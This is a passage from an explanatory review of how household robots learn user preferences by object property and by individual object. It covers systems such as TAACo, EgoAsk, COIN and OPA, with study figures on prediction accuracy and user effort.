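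| Answers used | Average rating (4 to 28) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 3.29 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.79 |

Fifty answers were nearly as good as a hundred, and would take about five minutes per feature at the study's estimate of eight to ten minutes per hundred. Fifty questions is far more than COIL asks, but the answers apply to every utensil with a known sharpness.

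Before each round, participants wrote down what they wanted. Six of the 12 simply wanted sharper utensils further away, and seven wanted the hand further from the stove as it got hotter. The others added conditions:

- One person didn't mind where the spoon and spatula went, but wanted the knife and fork to stay outside a certain range. Beyond that range, distance no longer mattered.
- Another wanted a zone of personal space that no utensil could enter, with a larger zone for sharper ones.
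- A third wanted the robot at least half a countertop's width from the stove if it was on at all, however hot it was.
- A fourth wanted more distance from a hotter stove, "except when there's a spatula in hand".

The agreement on sharpness and heat is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants read instructions that named the property to think about. For the stove, they had to say how its heat should affect the robot's distance. A participant who would otherwise have thought first about whether a child was in the room had no reason to mention it. One participant still rejected the premise and wanted the robot's hand to stay outside a fixed circle around the stove, whatever the context.

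The spatula exception also shows a limit of sharing preferences by property. The network can learn the exception here because each of the four utensils has a different sharpness value, so the value is enough to identify the spatula. But the participant presumably made the exception because people use spatulas at the stove, not because of how sharp they are. If the robot later picked up a plastic ruler with the same sharpness value, it could hold the ruler over a hot burner. The study included no new utensils, so it didn't test whether preferences taught for a knife would suit scissors.

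### TAACo: from fragility to "do it myself"

Properties can also help predict which tasks a person wants the robot to do. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024) presents a system called TAACo that chooses among four responses to a household task: do it now, do it later, remind the user, or leave it alone. These responses are the preference parameters here, rather than places for an object.

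TAACo describes each task through abstract concepts, such as whether an object is fragile or a job is mundane or noisy. The language model GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10 how well each concept fits each part of the task (the action, the wider activity, the objects and the locations). A small neural network then learns how one user's choices depend on these scores and on conditions such as whether the user is asleep. If a user doesn't want the robot to cook pasta because they are particular about food, TAACo can predict that they won't want it to cook an omelette either.

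Users can explain their choices, and their reasons can add new concepts to the list. Each person's list grew to between 23 and 27 concepts. Training also rewards the network for relying on the concepts that the user named.

The data came from interviews with five people aged 65 to 85, who each discussed 74 to 85 tasks. They agreed little with one another (average pairwise kappa of 0.23). Stating their preferences as explicit rules would have taken 76.5 rules per 100 scenarios, which would have saved little work over asking about each scenario.

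The next table shows how often each method predicted the right response to a new task after 40 pieces of feedback from the user. The figures for the rules and for GPT-4 alone are approximations calculated from other results in the study.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules based on the user's reasons | 46% |
| TAACo without concepts | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 with the full history of feedback | 61% |
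| TAACo without training on the user's reasons | 64.4% |
| TAACo | 70.9% |
| TAACo with corrected concept scores | 89% |

The concepts added about 12 percentage points, which is good evidence that they carry information from one task to another, at least for these five people. The explicit rules matched new tasks only 17% of the time, and otherwise the method defaulted to doing the task now.

In 9% of cases, TAACo went ahead with something the user wanted it to leave alone. It more often skipped a task the user wanted done, which is the less serious mistake for a robot near a stove or an electric drill.

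The last row suggests that wrong scores caused more errors than a lack of feedback did. However, the corrections came from the users' own reasons where available, apparently including their reasons for the tasks in the test. The 89% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a robot could achieve on its own.

Some wrong scores were plain mistakes. GPT-4 scored a pot as involving an open flame, so TAACo would not put the pots away, even though the user only wanted it to wait until they woke up. Newer language models may make fewer such mistakes, but they won't settle cases where people apply a concept differently. One participant trusted the robot to mix cake batter because it could follow a recipe, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it personally. TAACo uses the same concept scores for everyone, so it can learn that a user cares about a concept but not that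 they apply it in an unusual way.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) relies on a similar idea but gathers its evidence without asking questions. A model that interprets images rates the physical and mental demands of the tasks a user does alone and those they hand to the robot. If a receptionist usually asks for help when a job involves walking, and then says "assist the student", the robot may offer to escort the student to the washroom. This spares the user effort, but someone might do a job alone because they enjoy it or didn't think to ask for help.

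### A benchmark with many kinds of preference

Designers don't agree on which properties a household robot needs. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, published a set of simulated tests that covers 37 preferences. Eight concern how the robot moves, such as staying away from the stove, and 14 concern how it handles an object, such as picking it up by the handle. The other 15 affect what it chooses or where it puts things:

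| Basis | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Colour | green, red, yellow or blue objects |
| Size | bigger or smaller objects |
| Food group or taste | dairy products, sweet drinks, sour sauces |
| Packaging | boxed, bottled or canned goods |
| Category and place | food and drink in the upper drawer, kitchenware in the middle drawer |
| Quantity | a double portion |

Only the two drawer preferences resemble COIL's category rule. Li, Tang and colleagues chose preferences that a program could check and that fitted existing simulated scenes, so this doesn't show that people rarely sort by category. Fifteen people rated this group of 15 preferences the least plausible of the three groups, although it still scored 7.7 out of 10.

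The benchmark states each preference in words or hints at it in the request, so the robot doesn't have to work out from past choices that a user likes red things. But a robot can still fail to act on a preference it has been given. π0.5, one of the strongest robot-control models, completed 97.6% of tasks when there was no preference to follow, but only 19% when it had to follow one of these 15. After training on demonstrations, it satisfied the preferences 85% of the time in familiar layouts, but only 21% of the time when the same task and preference appeared in an unfamiliar layout.

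In a home, where the user may not state the preference, it can also be hard to tell which of an object's properties led the user to choose it. Suppose a user chooses a large red can over a small green box. They may like red things, large things or cans. If the robot next offers a small red box and a large green can, choosing the box would point to colour, but choosing the can could reflect either size or packaging. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people which example they prefer and which of its features they prefer, and reports that this reduces the number of comparisons needed. TAACo also improved when it used users' reasons, which suggests that it is worth asking for them.

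### When the robot lacks the right property

Systems that extend preferences by property replace the uniformity assumption with the assumption that the user wants objects with the same properties handled alike. This can hold only if the robot's description of objects includes the properties that matter to the user, and the robot also needs correct values for them. Similarly, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* that a robot learning from demonstrations has to determine which features are relevant before it can learn how they affect what the user wants, and that people often struggle to convey everything they want in a few examples.

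Suppose a robot like the one at the checkout has "heavy" and "sharp" on its list, but not "hot". It carries a hot baking tray past someone, and the user pushes the arm further away. The tray is heavy, so the robot changes its weights for heavy objects. It will now keep a cold casserole dish away from people but may still bring a small hot pan close to them. If the tray had none of the listed properties, the correction would change only the weights for the path as a whole, which apply equally to any object the robot carries.

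Patel and Chernova found similar gaps in TAACo. One user didn't want the robot to turn on the stove but was happy for it to pour oil into a pan on the stove. TAACo's description of each task lists the stove as an object but doesn't record what the robot does with it. Another user didn't want the robot to handle their pet, but TAACo's training examples didn't show this preference because they included no pet grooming.

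If a robot's description of objects omits a property that the user's preference depends on, a consistent user can look inconsistent, like the person with a breakfast shelf and a dinner shelf. A robot that estimates how uniform the user's habits are will conclude that they are mixed and ask more questions. This is safer than copying the preference to similar objects, but it doesn't identify the missing property.

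Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) argue that a robot in this position should ask the user to teach it the missing feature directly. The user provides a series of situations that runs from one where the feature is strong to one where it is absent. To teach closeness to a stove, for example, they could start with the robot's hand at the burner and move it steadily away. The robot learns a function whose value starts near 1, never rises and ends near 0. It can then use that function when learning later preferences.

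This works well for something that changes as the arm moves, but less well for a property of the object itself, because a person can't gradually blunt a knife in front of the robot. For such properties, it is easier to name a new concept, as TAACo's users did, and have a language model score other objects on it. The model can infer from the words "china cup" that the cup is probably fragile, but not that it belonged to the user's grandmother.

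## Objects that their owner treats as individuals

A robot can't learn some facts about an object from its name or appearance. A china cup may have belonged to the user's grandmother. A plain white mug on the draining board may be the flatmate's, so it doesn't go on the user's shelf. A jam jar with its label still on may hold screws and belong in the toolbox. The robot has to learn these facts from people, by asking them or by watching them for a long time. It also has to apply each fact only to that one object, because the other jam jars still belong in the kitchen.

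### How EgoAsk collects personal facts

EgoAsk, the system from Hu and colleagues, collects such facts through smart glasses. A camera in the glasses shows the robot what the user is handling. The robot asks its questions aloud and marks the object on the glasses' display. The user can answer, skip the question or volunteer something else.

The facts include who owns an object, what they use it for, who else may use it and where they keep it. Hu and colleagues mention emotional value only when they discuss earlier research, but EgoAsk could still ask about it because it has no fixed list of questions. It looks up household tasks that involve that kind of object, such as washing a cup, and a language model suggests personal information that would change how the robot does each task. For each suggestion, the model must give two possible answers and explain how the robot would act differently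 for each. One sample question in the model's instructions would suit the grandmother's cup: "Is there anything special I should know about cleaning this cup?"

To decide when to ask, the model scores each missing fact from 0 to 2 for its relevance to what the user is doing, and from 0 to 2 for its usefulness to the robot later. EgoAsk multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest product, or waits if every product is zero. These are plausible scores while the user drinks tea from the china cup:

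| Missing fact | Relevance now | Usefulness later | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user drinks from it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Whether guests may use it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Whether it needs special care in washing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The robot has to wait until the user washes the cup before it asks about washing. This makes the question easier to answer, but the scores don't reflect how serious a mistake would be, so a paper cup could get the same scores as the china one.

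The 18 participants in the study tidied three sets of five objects, and the robot could ask up to three questions about each object. Afterwards, the participants rated several kinds of effort from 1 to 7 (most effort).

| Kind of effort | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still doesn't know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
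| Recalling how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Coping with interruptions | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

The first two rows differ significantly across the three ways of teaching, but the evidence on interruptions is weaker. The interviews help explain the first row. One participant said that an object's use and usual place were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own." The owner of the jam jar may be so used to finding screws in it that they never think to tell the robot.

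Hu and colleagues measured how people felt about teaching the robot but didn't check whether its facts were accurate or complete. The participants also handled the researchers' objects and only imagined owning them, so nobody was teaching the robot about an heirloom of their own, such as a grandmother's cup.

EgoAsk stores each fact under one user and one object, and has no step that extends it to similar objects. The robot therefore does not apply the fact about the screws to the other jam jars, but it also learns nothing about the second dinner plate from the first. At three questions per object, a kitchen with 60 objects could require 180 answers.

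### Rules with a list of exceptions

A robot can avoid most of those questions if it combines general rules with facts about single objects. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that does this for permissions. It stores three things:

- general rules, such as "don't throw away anything that somebody owns"
- permissions for single objects, each of which allows or forbids one action on one object
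- the probability that each person owns each object

In one example, a robot is allowed to handle all of Blake's possessions except Blake's favourite pencil. The ban on touching the pencil goes into a list of permissions for single objects, which the robot checks before it acts.

The system also learns rules from these permissions. When a user forbids an action on an object, the system starts with a rule that covers every object and adds conditions, such as colour, position or owner, until the rule covers the forbidden object and as few permitted ones as possible. It adopts the rule only if the overlap with permitted objects is small enough. When a user allows something that a rule forbids, the system looks for a narrower condition to exclude from the rule. For example, if a rule forbids throwing away red objects and the user lets the robot throw away a red bottle top that nobody owns, the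 rule can narrow to red objects that somebody owns.

The system looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions it has received conflict with its current ones, which can keep a single unusual object from changing the rules. If Blake has allowed the robot to pick up 19 objects and forbidden it to pick up the pencil, only 5% conflict, so the pencil remains an exception. With only five permissions, including the one for the pencil, 20% would conflict and the system would look for a new rule. If the pencil were also Blake's only red possession, the robot could wrongly conclude that all of Blake's red things are forbidden.

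Tan and colleagues tested the rule learning on 20 simulated blocks, 15 of which belonged to three people. Three rules determined what the robot was allowed to do. When the system knew who owned what and received permissions for half of the blocks, its rules gave the right answer 94.5% of the time. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, they were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for assuming that everything is allowed. Every permission followed from the three rules, so no block was an exception like Blake's pencil. The experiment therefore shows that the system can learn rules from single cases, but not how well the rules and the exceptions work together.

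### Working out who owns what

The flatmate's mug is easier than the grandmother's cup in one respect, because people leave evidence of ownership. Tan and colleagues' system estimates an object's owner from its position, its colour and when each person last used it. It also learns from bans. If the robot is about to throw something away and a person stops it, this suggests that somebody owns the object:

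P(Casey owns it | ban) = P(ban | Casey owns it) × P(Casey owns it) / P(ban)

Suppose the robot knows only one person, Casey, and gives a 30% chance that a jar is Casey's. Its only rule is not to throw away what somebody owns. Casey then tells it not to throw away the jar. Under this rule, the probability of such a ban is 1 if Casey owns the jar, and 0.3 before the robot knows the owner. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the jar is Casey's becomes 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the robot is now certain. But Casey may only have meant that glass goes in the recycling. The robot can't consider this explanation because it has no rule about recycling.

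COIN, a newer system described in *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to score how likely each resident is to own an object. COIN is given each resident's role in the family, a record of who has used each object, and information about nearby and similar-looking objects. After scoring the residents, it shortlists possible owners, using a cut-off intended to include the true owner at least 80% of the time. It asks a question unless the scores of the people on the shortlist are very high.

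In a simulated home with three residents and 34 objects, COIN identified exactly the right owner or owners 98.8% of the time. It could tell a borrower from an owner, which a robot that considers only who last used an object cannot do. But the high accuracy comes partly from the residents' answers to its questions. COIN could ask as many questions as there were objects, and its standard for skipping a question was so strict that only about 5% of the examples used to set it would have passed.

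COIN also made a mistake that resembles a bad category update. It inferred that the son's cup belonged to his mother because its inferences about other objects pointed to her. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the result as consistent across the household but wrong for that cup. An inference about ownership can spread between objects in the same way as a preference for a bin, and it can miss the same kind of exception.

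### One correction, one object

Object Preference Adaptation (OPA) instead gives each object its own settings. Shek, Su and colleagues (2022) designed it, in *Learning from Physical Human Feedback*, for a robot arm that moves past objects on its way to a goal. The preferences are how close the arm should come to each object and how it should turn its hand near it.

Each object pulls the arm closer or pushes it away, and the arm moves in the combined direction:

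direction = sum of all pushes and pulls / length of that sum

A neural network calculates each push or pull from the object's position and a few numbers called preference features. One number sets how strongly the object attracts or repels the arm. Another sets whether the object affects the angle of the robot's hand, and four more describe that angle. The network first trains on computer-generated paths to learn how attraction and repulsion work in general. When a person later pushes the arm onto a better path, OPA leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the preference features until the predicted path matches the correction.

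Because there are so few numbers to change, one correction is often enough. In a test on a real arm, the robot had to bring cans close to a person and turn them to a particular angle. OPA received one correction, while two competing methods that learned new features from scratch received ten each. Shek and colleagues then tested all three in five new scenes. OPA remained accurate, but one of the others did well only in the original scene, and the other did poorly in the original and new scenes alike. OPA also needed only about a second to adapt. However, the pull toward the person was sometimes so strong that the arm never reached its goal, so the researchers had to add a separate planning step.

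*Learning from Physical Human Feedback*, a master's thesis by Shek (2022), includes a study in which ten students corrected a simulated arm by pressing keys. In one task, they turned a pan to the angle they wanted, and the robot then tried to reproduce that angle. Their median rating of the result was 4 out of 5. Shek reports an average error of 0.26 on a scale that ends at 1.57, but the scale measures half the angle of rotation, so the pan was off by about 30 degrees on average. An error of that size may be acceptable when someone only wants to look at a pan, but it could spill a full cup.

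### How far a correction carries

With OPA, the robot ignores a new object by default, because the object's attraction value starts halfway between "attract" and "repel", whatever its type. If a user pushes the arm away from one vase and then buys another, the correction doesn't carry over, and the robot could knock the second vase over. In a kitchen with 60 objects, a user might have to correct the robot 60 times, each time possibly after a near miss.

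The result is different for objects in the robot's hand. In a demonstration by Shek, a robot held up boxes so that an inspector could scan their barcodes. After one correction, it held the next box at the right angle. When cans arrived, it held the first one at the wrong angle, and the inspector had to correct it again. OPA doesn't register what the robot is holding. It had stored the angle as a preference about the inspector, so it applied the correction for boxes to anything the robot picked up. If a box had arrived after the cans, the robot would presumably have held it at the wrong angle again, but the demonstration ended before one did.

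OPA therefore shares too little between two vases and too much between a box and a can. Starting each new object with the settings of the most similar known object might fix the problem with the vases. The robot would keep its distance from the second vase from the beginning, and a later correction could change that vase's settings without affecting the first's.

### Recognising the object again

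Facts about a single object are useless if the robot can't recognise it next week. Shek and colleagues assume that the robot can identify every object uniquely, and in Shek's demonstration the researchers entered the positions by hand. EgoAsk tries to recognise objects by their appearance. It keeps several pictures of each known object, converts them into lists of numbers and compares these with what the camera sees now. The score for a known object is its average similarity over the best three pictures. EgoAsk accepts a match only if it passes two tests:

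best score ≥ threshold

best score − second-best score ≥ margin

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the margin is 0.05. If the grandmother's cup scores 0.93 and the next most similar cup scores 0.70, the robot has found the grandmother's cup. If two matching cups score 0.93 and 0.91, the gap is too small and the second test fails. EgoAsk then treats the cup's identity as unsettled and attaches no personal facts to it.

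This keeps the robot from recording a fact about the wrong cup, but the robot still has to decide how to handle a cup it can't identify. If it applies the rule for ordinary cups, it may put the precious one in the dishwasher. It would be safer to follow the strictest instruction for any cup that this one might be, or to ask.

A failed match can also go unnoticed. If an object's match scores against everything in memory stay low for long enough, EgoAsk creates a new record for it, so a known cup seen from an unfamiliar angle could lose its history. EgoAsk reduces this risk by saving varied views of each object, but participants reported problems with object recognition. For a few important objects, a small sticker on the base would probably be more reliable.

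### Keeping the exception

Once the robot has recognised the object, it needs a record that later answers about other objects can't overwrite. Under COIL's category update, later answers of "bin A" for plates and glasses could outweigh the user's answer that the blue mug goes in bin B.

The remedy is to store what the user said about an object separately from what the robot has inferred. The robot uses the category estimate only if the user hasn't given a direct answer about the object. Later answers can then change the category estimate while the blue mug stays in bin B. The exception can still count as evidence about the category, as it does in the model of Kemp and colleagues.

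Keeping objects separate doesn't fully prevent overwriting. In Shek's demonstration, the inspector first taught the arm to avoid an obstacle and then corrected only the angle of a box. OPA also adjusted its position settings. Because the arm had barely moved, almost any position values fitted the second correction, so OPA often lost what it had learned about the obstacle. Shek fixed this by accepting new settings only if they made the predicted path much more accurate.

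The record should also include the user's exact conditions. EgoAsk keeps words such as "only" and "today", so "don't use this mug today" shouldn't become a permanent ban. It saves the source and time of each fact and replaces a fact when the user explicitly corrects it. Users also need to see what it has saved. One participant objected to the reply "Okay, I've remembered it" because it didn't show what the robot had remembered. Hu and colleagues recommend letting users inspect, change and delete these records, since the flatmate may move out or the screws may go into a different jar.

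In a shared home, the robot must also decide whose claims about ownership to accept. In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, a robot refused to throw away an object for a second person because it treated the first person as the object's owner. When the second person claimed to be the only owner, the robot threw the object away. A careless flatmate could get rid of the grandmother's cup by making the same claim.

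### Asking before touching

The robot should ask about some objects before it handles them, especially when a mistake would be irreversible. Tan and colleagues' robot compares the probability that an action is forbidden with a threshold chosen by the user. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to somebody and the threshold is 80%, it throws the wallet away. A single threshold for all actions is hard to defend. Moving a wallet to another shelf does little harm, but the robot should ask before throwing it away, even if there is only a small chance that somebody owns it.

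EgoAsk can learn about an object before the robot touches it, because it asks questions while the user is handling things. But it asks about the object that takes up the most space in the camera's view, so it may never ask about a cup that the user keeps at the back of a cabinet because it is too precious to use.

Robots could look for other signs that they should ask about an object. A jam jar in a toolbox, or a cup that nobody has moved for a year, may be there for a reason. None of the studies of EgoAsk, COIN, OPA or Tan and colleagues' system tests how well such signs identify the objects that people care about.

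The robot could also begin by asking whether there is anything it shouldn't touch or that belongs to somebody else. This one open question would take far less effort than asking about 60 objects. But EgoAsk's participants worried about leaving things out when they had to decide what to teach, and one said he or she would omit whatever seemed self-evident. The answer would probably miss a few objects, so the robot would still need to check before throwing away or washing something it had never handled.
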